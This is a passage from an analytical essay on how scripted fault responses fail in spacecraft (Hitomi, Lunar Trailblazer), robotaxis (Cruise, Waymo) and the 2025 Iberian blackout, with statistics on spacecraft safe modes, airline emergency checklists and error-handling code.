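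Before safe hold, Hitomi was turning at about 0.006 degrees per second. JAXA calculates that the boom would break at 90 to 125 degrees per second, depending on the axis, and the solar panels at about 150. Roughly half an hour after safe hold began, the boom and probably both panels broke off.

The last part of this account is a reconstruction, because JAXA received no data from Hitomi after 10:04. JAXA's engineers ran a simulation with the wrong settings that had been uploaded to the satellite, and the simulated satellite spun faster until its panels would have broken. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* places the upload after the satellite entered safe mode, but JAXA's report dates it to four weeks earlier. The satellite's last safeguard had therefore been defective since February, and nobody found out because Hitomi had not yet needed it.

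### Lunar Trailblazer's false alarms

Lunar Trailblazer weighed 200 kilograms and cost $72 million. It belonged to a programme in which NASA accepts more risk and requires less oversight to keep costs down. After leaving its rocket on 26 February 2025, the craft had to power itself up, unfold its solar arrays and turn them to the Sun. NASA (2025) reported that operators made contact on schedule but then received signs of intermittent power problems. They lost the signal about 11 hours after the first contact.

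*Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) presents the findings of a NASA board, chaired by Melito, that interviewed more than 50 people. The public learned of the findings a year after the launch, when the American broadcaster NPR, which had requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, published *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026).

Much of the trouble came from a response to excessive voltage, similar to the example rule for the spacecraft bus. It triggered four times in flight, each time falsely, because its voltage limit was too low. A power specialist had corrected the limit before launch, but the correction never reached the final fault-protection documents or the software. The false trips were harmful because they led to resets, which returned the craft to its stored settings.

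One of those stored settings pointed the solar arrays the wrong way. Safe mode turned the arrays with fixed commands that contained a sign error. Engineers had defined each array's axis of rotation as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, which swaps clockwise and anticlockwise. For example, an array that had to turn 90 degrees to face the Sun would turn 90 degrees the other way and end up facing directly away. NPR reports that Trailblazer's arrays were 180 degrees off. Engineers had designed safe mode on the assumption that the arrays would face the Sun once it had sent the commands.

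The operators found the error and turned the arrays around. However, they did not change the copy of the setting stored in the memory that survives a reset, so the next reset turned the arrays away from the Sun again.

### Responses that interfered with each other

JPL assumes in its designs that only one response runs at a time. On Trailblazer, the over-voltage response should have stopped the safe-mode sequence, but it used an abort command that did not work with the flight software. The two sequences conflicted over control of the arrays, and the main computer rebooted.

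The board criticises the design of the whole protection system, in which two parallel authorities, instead of one, could put the craft into a safe state. The system combined a commercial software package with on-board sequences. Lockheed Martin, the builder, had not examined what happened when sequences ran at the same time, and the team tested only some of the demanding cases because it lacked time and money.

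The power supply also reset for other reasons. During assembly, engineers had repeatedly seen errors on an internal data link, which they decided to handle with a fault response, and the craft reacted differently after each reset. They had also seen the commercial power supply reset and recognised that it did not really suit the mission, but thought it was too late to replace it. Melito calls it poor practice to use fault protection to control behaviour with an "unknown root cause". In flight, the response to errors between the computer and the power unit caused further resets.

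One of these resets probably ended normal contact. It opened all the power switches, including the radio's, and left the communications software with a wrong record of the radio's state. The radio then came back with the wrong settings. For four hours the operators could detect its signal, but it could not accept commands or send data. This prevented them from carrying out their plan to turn the arrays to the Sun and send files that would correct safe mode and the voltage limit. The radio's settings were correct after its third restart, but it lost power within five minutes because the battery was nearly empty.

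The board also lists the craft reaching a "reboot dead-end limit" as a root cause. Like the last line of the worked rule, a limit on reboots prevents an endless loop, but it is safe only if the craft is in a tolerable state when the reboots stop or somebody on the ground can take over.

Ground staff were poorly equipped to take over. They had no formal anomaly-response team, and nobody was clearly in charge once the anomalies began. Some staff worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. The craft also lacked the received-command counter that earlier designs had included, which left the operators confused about its state. JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025) describes months of listening for a signal, until the mission ended on 31 July.

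### Unforeseen events and badly written scripts

Some of the problems in these accounts were errors in the script itself. Hitomi's thruster settings would have been wrong in any emergency, and Trailblazer's safe mode would have turned the arrays the wrong way even if nothing else had failed. The three ways of failing (no response, misreading and wrong state) do not cover such errors, because they describe what happens when a script is applied to an event it does not suit.

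| Step | Kind of failure | Was the script itself wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Hitomi rejects correct star data | Misreading | No, but it assumed the tracker was at fault |
| Hitomi's Sun alarm stays silent | No response to a wrong orientation estimate | No, but the designers left out other triggers |
| Hitomi's magnets fail to relieve the wheels | Wrong state | No |
| Hitomi's thrusters speed up the spin | None of the three | Yes, wrong signs |
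| Trailblazer's voltage response starts | Misreading | Yes, wrong limit |
| Trailblazer's arrays turn from the Sun | None of the three | Yes, wrong sign |
| Two Trailblazer responses collide | Wrong state | Yes, the abort command failed |
| Resets undo the correction to the arrays | Wrong state | Partly, the stored setting was wrong |
| Trailblazer's radio restarts with wrong settings | Wrong state | Probably, the software lost track of the radio |
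| Trailblazer's reboots reach their limit | No response | Partly, no further step followed |

Most of Trailblazer's failures clearly began with errors in its scripts, and the board found that all the contributing data, settings and limits were in the flight software and its sequences. Some of these labels are debatable. The magnet failure, for example, could count as a misreading, because the magnets were operated using a false orientation. Designers foresee excessive voltage, resets and turns towards the Sun, so the loss is weak evidence that scripts fail on unforeseen events and better evidence that a small team under pressure can write bad scripts.

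The Hitomi accident is a stronger example of an unforeseen event, although people knew beforehand about the separate problems involved. The star tracker had already briefly lost its lock 15 times. Before launch, reviewers had discussed the jump in the bias estimate and decided to leave the filter alone, though not all of them agreed. The design could not handle a loss of lock just after the filter restarted.

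Hitomi's designers made safe hold hard to trigger to protect observing time, and it started six hours late. Trailblazer's voltage response, by contrast, triggered far too easily.

### Testing, cross-checks or diagnosis

A simulator test might have saved Hitomi despite the earlier failures. JAXA's simulation after the accident showed the satellite spinning up, so the same simulation in February would very likely have exposed the wrong signs in the settings. With correct settings, safe hold should have steadied the satellite and turned its panels to the Sun.

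A cross-check between sensors could have saved Hitomi earlier, without using the thrusters. JAXA gives the example of a Sun sensor with a wider view that starts safe hold when the Sun is more than 30 degrees from where it should be. This would have started a version of safe hold that uses the wheels, switched to the spare computer and reset the bias estimate. The magnets could then have worked normally. Instead, the wheels overloaded, and the spacecraft went almost directly to using its thrusters. JAXA now advises its projects to check the Sun sensor or the power supply when star data are unavailable.

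Model-based diagnosis, which searches for component states that would explain the readings, might also have found the problem. A wrong bias estimate would explain both the falling power and the disagreement between the star tracker and the gyroscopes, while a broken star tracker would explain only the disagreement. The program could have identified the wrong estimate only if its model included errors in the software's own estimates. JAXA thought a fault in the gyroscopes or the control computer very unlikely, so a model limited to broken hardware would not have contained the right explanation. A cross-check needs no such model, only one comparison.

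On-board diagnosis might have been more useful once the thrusters were firing, because nobody had written a response for thrusters that push the wrong way. The spin built up over about half an hour, which was long enough for a program to detect that the firings were making it worse. A simple rule could also have stopped the firings, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

The Trailblazer board says that an end-to-end test, in which engineers command the arrays with the final flight software and check which way they face, should have caught the pointing error. The test was on the project's list of mandatory tests, but the team never ran it with the final software. When they tested the motors, they noted that the two arrays turned in opposite directions, then closed the note with the comment that the software allowed for this. Shortly before shipping the craft, when the arrays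 could no longer move, they loaded a new safe-mode configuration.

The array test would not have fixed the voltage limit, the conflict between responses or the radio. However, the board thinks the team could have recovered from any one of the anomalies with enough time, and working arrays would have given them more time.

A check on the arrays' output would have been more useful than a second voltage sensor. The limit was wrong, so accurate readings from both sensors would have exceeded it and still caused false trips. With an output check, a rule could have turned the arrays the other way if they produced no power in sunlight. The rule would have survived each reset because it would have been part of the stored software. In 2016 JAXA was developing a similar method for another satellite, SLATS, which would find the Sun by the power from its panels.

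Trailblazer's operators had already diagnosed the pointing error and prepared the corrections, but could not get them to the craft. A reasoning program on board would not have needed the radio, which is the best argument for one in this case. But its model would probably have come from the same design documents, with the same axis definitions and voltage limit. The program would then have predicted full power from arrays that faced away from the Sun, and might have attributed the shortfall to the panels or the wiring. It would also have had to run on a computer that kept rebooting and sometimes seemed too heavily loaded to finish its normal tasks.

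Hindsight makes tests look easier to choose than they were, since investigators already know which fault to look for. This matters little for the array test and the thruster simulation, which the projects had planned but failed to carry out. It matters more for conflicts between responses. Curiosity's 39 responses, for example, form 741 pairs, and whether two of them interfere may depend on which starts first and by how much. A single authority that runs one response at a time would prevent most of these conflicts without the need to test for them, though it would still have to choose which response to run.

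## Accident investigations: robotaxis and a power grid

On one spacecraft, a single authority can keep two responses from conflicting. On a street or a power grid, each vehicle or power plant has its own responses, and no one makes them act one at a time. A response that protects one machine can also hurt people or damage equipment nearby. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then worsened her injuries by pulling over. In the same city in 2025, a power cut left robotaxis stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff. In Spain and Portugal that year, power plants disconnected from a grid whose voltage was too high, which raised the voltage further and led to a blackout.

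### A pull-over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal and stopped partway. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet further with her underneath.

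Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes of the accident. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out a response its designers had meant for a different kind of collision.

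When Cruise's software detected a collision, it chose a manoeuvre based on what the car had hit and with which side. It treated anything other than a vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible person, so the choice did not depend on recognising the pedestrian, whom the software had tracked only intermittently after the Nissan hit her.

It did depend on her position, which the software took from the last measurements before the impact. By then she was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with lasers, could detect only one raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

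The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact. After a side impact, its rule was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
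| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to her body resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel has turned differently from the others, and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The stop at the end was also a scripted response. Its designers wrote it for malfunctions that impair the car's ability to drive, and it worked without the software ever recognizing that a person was causing the trouble. It limited the harm from the earlier response, which had relied on a wrong diagnosis. Without the stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

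Koopman argues that the robotaxi had plenty of evidence about where the pedestrian was. It had tracked her for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, one of its cameras captured that collision, and another showed her legs the whole time she was under the robotaxi. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

A program that reasoned about where the missing pedestrian must be might have kept the car still. It would have needed to keep her in its model of the scene after the sensors lost her, which Cruise's tracking software did not do. A much simpler rule would also have worked: after hitting what might be a person, the car stays stopped until somebody has located that person.

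### Why pulling over was a sensible rule

After most collisions, nobody is under the car, and moving it out of the way makes sense because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. Exponent reports that Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman thinks public pressure may also have played a part, because people had strongly criticised Cruise after its cars broke down and blocked streets.

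The rule can look right on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 minor side collisions. Other vehicles run into ten of the cars if they all stay in their lanes, while one car drags a person if they all pull over. Pulling over is ten times better by a simple count of accidents, but most people would think one dragging much worse than ten dented cars.

A third option is to wait a few seconds while remote staff look through the cameras. If the wait leads to one extra collision but lets the staff spot the person under the car, it is better than either fixed rule. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision. In the San Francisco accident, the car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

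Cruise instead changed the script by recalling the software of 950 cars in November 2023. It told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the summary that closed its investigation, describes the defect as the car pulling over when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise went out of business, so nobody knows how well the new rule would have worked on the road over time.

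On either of two counts, Cruise cars had been in far too few collisions with pedestrians for the designers to learn that the rule for side impacts failed when the software misjudged the side. Quinn Emanuel calls the accident the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. NHTSA, which examined 2,759 reports from the company, counted five collisions with pedestrians and three injuries.

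The investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent thinks it may not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But Exponent also calculates that the car would have missed her completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in its lane. It started braking only 0.25 seconds before. Koopman concludes that a faster response would have prevented the impact or made it less severe, and adds that the Nissan's collision with her was already a warning.

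Both reports deserve some caution. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and much of the description of the collision software is blacked out in the public version of its analysis. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. That makes the admissions in them about the pull-over more credible, since Cruise had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

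The accident also exposed a problem with the remote workers who were supposed to back up the software. According to Cruise's interview notes, one worker saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview them to confirm this. An engineer who had looked up the remote centre's data sent the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident. Cruise staff then briefed regulators without pointing out the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits.

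### A blackout that made the cars ask for help together

Waiting for remote staff works only if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which has the same owner as Google, was running robotaxis there. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars.

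Waymo's cars have a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. The company says in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes requests confirmation of its choice from a human, and the blackout caused so many requests so quickly that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road for an answer.

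The delays affected the emergency services. At 5:46 p.m., San Francisco's mayor texted the head of Waymo that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to copies of the messages cited in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park or return to their depots. The city needed the cars to pull over, although the same action had made matters worse for the pedestrian in the Cruise accident.

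The scale of the stoppage is less certain. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. These figures reportedly come from a public hearing. Dividing either figure by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because cars may have stopped for other reasons, such as the citywide traffic jams the blackout caused.

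### A queue sized for independent requests

A simple queue shows how a human back-up can work well for months and then fail within minutes. The numbers are invented, because Waymo has not said how many people were answering requests or how long the cars waited.

Suppose 300 cars each send a request for help once every two hours on average, at unrelated times. That makes 2.5 requests a minute. Five agents, who take 30 seconds per request, can answer ten a minute. According to standard queueing theory, only about one request in 100 waits, and those that do wait eight seconds on average. More than ten requests arrive in the same minute about once every 11 days, and the agents clear the excess quickly. From this record, the company would think it had more than enough staff.

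Now suppose that the traffic lights fail everywhere, and that each car still moving reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five of these signals.

```
requests from each moving car:     1 every 10 minutes
requests from 300 moving cars:     30 per minute
answers from 5 agents:             10 per minute
```

The queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the growth slows, and after ten minutes about 126 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 200 cars, because the 100 still moving send only the ten requests a minute that the agents can handle. Each stopped car then waits in the road for about 20 minutes. Real queues could be worse, because stationary cars block junctions and create more confusing scenes for other cars.

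A common cause breaks JPL's assumption of one fault at a time in the same way, but here every car can be working properly. Testing one car would not reveal the shortage, which appears only when the whole fleet shares a problem.

The company could hire more staff, but it would need 15 agents just to match the initial 30 requests a minute, and they would be busy about 8% of the time on an ordinary day. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, an engineer who used to advise NHTSA, argues that the federal government should require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. The back-up staff could come from other duties or from cities unaffected by the blackout, which would cost less than keeping them idle.

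The cars could also request confirmation less often. If they needed it at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in five, the same five agents would receive 7.5 requests a minute and the average wait would be about 11 seconds. Waymo announced a remedy closer to this, a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

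The update gives the cars information that lets them decide more for themselves, which removes the bottleneck but also a safeguard. If staff almost always agreed with the car, little safety is lost. But Waymo gives no figure for how often its staff correct a car's choice at a dark signal, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks were adding.

Regulators could fill some of these gaps. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said after the blackout that they were looking into the incident, and the department was already working on standards for remote drivers. For now, the explanation of why the cars stopped comes mainly from Waymo. It is plausible, because the company had little to gain from admitting that its back-up was overloaded, but it leaves out the figures needed to check it.

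### Power plants that disconnected one after another

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). ENTSO-E appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final one in March 2026.

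The problem was excessive voltage. In an alternating-current grid, voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the lines without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little electricity, so voltage tends to rise at those times. Power plants can absorb the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when the voltage is high.

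Power plants also have a scripted response to protect their equipment, which is to disconnect if the voltage at the plant exceeds a limit. This rule is reasonable for each plant, much like the spacecraft rule that sheds an instrument. But when a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, it stops absorbing it, which raises the voltage at all the other plants.

In an invented example of how this can spread, each connected plant lowers the grid's voltage by three kilovolts (kV), and the plants have slightly different limits.

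```
plant:                   A      B      C      D      E
disconnects above (kV):  436    438    439    442    444

voltage at the start             434 kV
another plant fails              437 kV
A disconnects                    440 kV
B and C disconnect               446 kV
D and E disconnect               452 kV
```

If the grid had started at 430 kV, the first failure would have raised it to only 433 kV and nothing more would have happened. The margin between the normal voltage and the plants' limits therefore matters as much as the limits. That margin was small in Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing for journalists, notes that Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, whereas Portugal allowed only 420 kV.

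The cascade took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, Spain's grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in the province of Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

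Some plants may have disconnected too readily. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. It is hard to tell which disconnections were false trips. In one case described in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the factual report gives a grid voltage of 435.4 kV, just over Spain's limit. The loss of the plant may itself have affected that reading, and the panel did not yet know why the plant had disconnected.

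### What left the voltage so hard to control

The panel lists a combination of factors rather than a single cause, and several of them were sensible responses to other problems. Earlier that day, power had been oscillating across the grid, and the French and Spanish operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. The procedure worked, but it reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also led operators to disconnect some shunt reactors.

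Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, regardless of the grid's voltage. For example, a solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units after halving its output, even if the voltage was already too high. Spain's conventional power stations were supposed to help control voltage, but the panel found that their support was not effective.

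People could not make up for this in time. Spanish operators connect shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but switching it on took longer than the cascade allowed. Even with unlimited staff, the grid would have needed something faster than manual switching. Waymo had too few remote staff to handle a sudden rush of requests.

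### Load shedding for the wrong problem

Spain and Portugal also had an automatic defence plan against grid collapse. When power plants disconnect, consumers draw more power than the remaining plants produce, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz. The plan then restores the balance by disconnecting some consumers, which is load shedding on a much larger scale than on a spacecraft.

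The frequency did fall and start the plan, but too late to prevent the blackout. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports a drop to 48 hertz. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the panel's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, puts the point of no return at 12:33:18, when the fall in frequency set off the plans.

The panel concludes in its briefing that load shedding could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". In the terms used for spacecraft, this is a wrong-state failure. The measurement was right, and disconnecting consumers is a sound response to a shortage of generation. But the shortage arose because high voltage had caused plants to disconnect, and load shedding does not lower the voltage. As long as the voltage stayed high, more plants could disconnect and the shortage would return.

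In its briefing, the panel found that the defence plan started but could not stop the collapse. It did not conclude there that load shedding raised the voltage. Load shedding could have done so, because fewer consumers means less power in the lines, and the panel identifies lightly loaded lines as a cause of rising voltage. Its diagram of causes also includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by consumers and generators.

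Like safe mode, load shedding needs no diagnosis, but it fails when the original cause keeps removing generation faster than the plan can compensate.

A diagnosis program would have had about 20 seconds between the first large loss of generation and the point of no return, and only about two seconds after the loss in Badajoz. It would also have needed equipment to control, such as reactors that it could switch automatically. With a better rule, a plant could absorb more reactive power whenever the voltage rises, without any diagnosis. The panel recommends stronger voltage control by generators and considers the necessary technology already available. It also wants defence plans to account for fast voltage changes, which would make them a foreseen event.

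## Records of many events: how often scripted responses suffice

Hitomi, Lunar Trailblazer, the Cruise car and the Iberian grid have long investigation reports because something went badly wrong. When a scripted response works, the operators usually publish a short notice, if anything. In October 2018, a gyroscope on the Chandra X-ray telescope produced three seconds of bad data, from which the on-board computer calculated a wrong momentum and put the telescope into safe mode. *Chandra Goes In And Out Of Safe Mode* (Cowing, 2018) quotes a NASA update from five days later, which said that Chandra was pointing normally again. The incident never became well known, as Hitomi's loss did, although both began with a wrong calculation of the spacecraft's motion.

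If nobody counts the successes, ten reports of failed safe modes could come from 20 entries into safe mode or from 2,000, a failure rate of 50% or 0.5%. Companies sometimes publish their successes, as Waymo did with its 7,000 crossings of dark junctions, but they choose what to count. Studies that collect many events of one kind, whether they ended well or badly, give a better estimate of the failure rate.

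### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL compiled a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, from Galileo, launched in 1989, to missions still flying in 2018. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fitted statistical curves to these records in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019). On average, a spacecraft entered safe mode every 245 days and took 56 hours to recover.

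Both the intervals and the recovery times vary widely around their averages. On the fitted curves, half of the intervals are shorter than about 150 days, but a fifth are longer than 400. More than a quarter of recoveries take over three days, and about one in 20 belongs to a separate group that takes around nine days.

The curve for the intervals also implies that the longer a spacecraft goes without entering safe mode, the less likely it is to do so on any given day. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, compares this to "infant mortality" in machines, where defective parts fail early. The pattern may instead arise because some spacecraft enter safe mode often and others rarely, so most of the long intervals come from the reliable ones. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that Cassini's safe mode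 in November 2010 was its second in more than six years at Saturn. At the average rate, it would have had about nine in that time.

The analysis leaves out the quiet period between a spacecraft's last entry and the end of its record, which makes entries look somewhat more frequent than they were. It also assumes that one entry never leads to another, so its results apply poorly to a chain of resets like Lunar Trailblazer's. Nearly every mission has at least one entry with an incomplete recovery record.

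The database sorts causes into environmental, hardware, operations, software and unknown. Someone had to judge each cause from log entries, and the answer isn't always clear. If an operator uploads a wrong limit and the software then trips on it, the cause could be operations or software. More importantly for scripted responses, the groups don't separate foreseen events from unforeseen ones. They are also far too broad to use in the Good–Turing estimate of unseen event types.

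### The cost of a safe mode that works

A spacecraft that enters safe mode twice a year and needs four days to recover each time loses 8 of 365 days, or about 2.2% of its operating time. The averages from the database give a smaller loss:

```
entries per year:     365 / 245          =  1.49
recovery per year:    1.49 × 56 hours    =  83 hours, or 3.5 days
share of the year:    3.5 / 365          =  about 1%
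```

However, operators must first notice that the spacecraft is in safe mode, and afterwards they must restart its normal work. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission with one radio contact every three days and 12 hours for the restart. If the spacecraft waits a day and a half on average for the next contact, each safe-mode entry interrupts normal work for about 104 hours. The spacecraft then loses about 6.5 days a year, or 1.8%, which is close to the loss in the first example.

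They ran the simulation a million times with each of three statistical models and took as a near-worst case the total outage that only three missions in 1,000 exceeded. It came to 82 to 85 days of the six-year mission, or 3.7% to 3.9%.

These figures suggest that on-board reasoning could save little time on routine faults. A program that diagnosed and repaired every fault instantly would give an average mission back about 2% of its operating time. Most of the case for such a program therefore has to rest on preventing rare losses and on the occasions when a pause does far more harm than the lost time alone.

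Radiation disabled the Dawn spacecraft's ion engine on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres, and the spacecraft spent a week in safe mode. According to Behind the Black's *Chandra in safe mode*, this delayed its arrival by a month. An ion engine pushes weakly for months at a time, so a missed week of thrust can put the spacecraft on a slower path. Cassini probably lost the observations from one flyby of Saturn's moon Titan when it entered safe mode in 2010, but it had 53 more flybys planned. A probe that passes its target only once could lose most of its mission if it spent a few days in safe mode during the flyby.

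### Spacecraft lost after entering safe mode

Pujari and colleagues do not report how many of the 240 safe-mode entries ended with the loss of the spacecraft. At least one of the 21 spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, was lost this way. It entered safe mode in November 2006 with its batteries facing the Sun, which overheated them, according to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*. One loss is about 0.4% of the entries, or 5% of the spacecraft. These are minimums because there may have been other losses.

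The same list includes NEAR, a probe that entered safe mode and tumbled out of control during its first attempt to orbit the asteroid Eros in 1998, before its operators recovered it. NEAR is not among the 21 spacecraft in the database, so the database omits at least one interplanetary mission that came close to disaster.

Records are even poorer for small missions, which are also the most likely to have badly tested scripts. NASA's *On-Orbit Fault Recovery* describes small satellites as typically much less reliable than traditional spacecraft. It also cites research that found many failures of CubeSats (satellites built from standard ten-centimetre cubes) are never thoroughly investigated.

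Future spacecraft may also behave differently from those in the database. Engineers at JPL consider the current design of fault protection "not sustainable" as spacecraft become more autonomous. A spacecraft that chooses more of its own activities could get into more untested situations, so its safe-mode rate might be higher even with better hardware.

### Emergencies in airliners

An airline's emergency checklists are also scripts, though pilots carry them out. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a collection of voluntary incident reports, for emergencies between January 1999 and July 2000 and found slightly more than 250 reports. More than half concerned other matters, such as pilots who flew past an assigned heading. A team of researchers and airline pilots read the remaining 107.

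*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) divided the 107 events into "textbook" emergencies and the rest. A textbook emergency generally involved a single malfunction that had a good checklist and that crews had practised in a simulator.

| | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergencies | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other emergencies | 6 | 79 | 85 |

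Crews handled 86% of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7% of the others. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that scripts fail outside the cases they were written for. An emergency with no good checklist was not a textbook case, and the lack of a checklist could also count as a problem with how it was handled. An emergency that was not handled well also did not necessarily end in a crash, and the study notes that emergencies in flight rarely lead to accidents.

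Voluntary reporting also distorts the percentages, because pilots have less reason to report an emergency that went smoothly. Suppose, with invented rates, that pilots report one in five emergencies that go badly and one in 100 that go well. The 6 good reports of unusual emergencies would represent 600 events, and the 79 bad reports would represent 395. Crews would have handled 60% of unusual emergencies well, instead of 7%. The share of textbook emergencies handled well would rise from 86% to 99%, and textbook cases would make up two thirds of all emergencies instead of a fifth.

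Crews still do better on textbook emergencies after this correction. The gap could be misleading if pilots were much more willing to report textbook emergencies that went smoothly than unusual ones that did, but there is no obvious reason they would be. The study is therefore decent evidence that unusual emergencies go worse, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they go badly.

The individual reports are more useful than the percentages because they include examples of all three ways scripts fail. One crew had no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Other pilots described smoke alarms with a history of false warnings and worried that crews would start to ignore them. Another crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and used a checklist written for the same failure in flight, and the plane ran off the end of the taxiway. The Boeing 757 checklist for cabin smoke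 had pilots switch off a fan that was the main cooling for the plane's equipment on the ground.

Pilots can also combine scripts in ways no one planned. In 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, mostly from memory. No checklist covered the whole event, but many individual steps were still right, and the crew chose which ones to take and in what order.

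They could do this because they knew their aircraft. In Sweden in 1991, ice damaged the engines of an MD-81 during take-off, and they began to surge. An automatic system then increased engine power, which worsened the surging and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor their airline knew the system existed.

### Fallback code that rarely runs

In a 2003 talk also called *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes pointed out that crews practise emergency procedures twice a year or less and rarely use them. Error-handling code also runs rarely, only after something else has failed, so mistakes in it can stay hidden, as Hitomi's wrong thruster settings did.

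Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied such code in five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers. The programs are not safety-critical, and their developers work to different standards from those who write flight software. They are relevant because they were also designed to survive the failure of individual parts.

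The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010, read the code and discussions for each, and reproduced 73 of them. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of those 48, or 92%, the software had detected an error that should have been survivable and then handled it wrongly. Among the less severe failures, the share was 25%.

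The 92% does not mean that error handlers usually fail. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the many errors that the software handled correctly. Systems designed to survive single failures should also produce a high figure, since a catastrophe usually requires the fallback to fail too.

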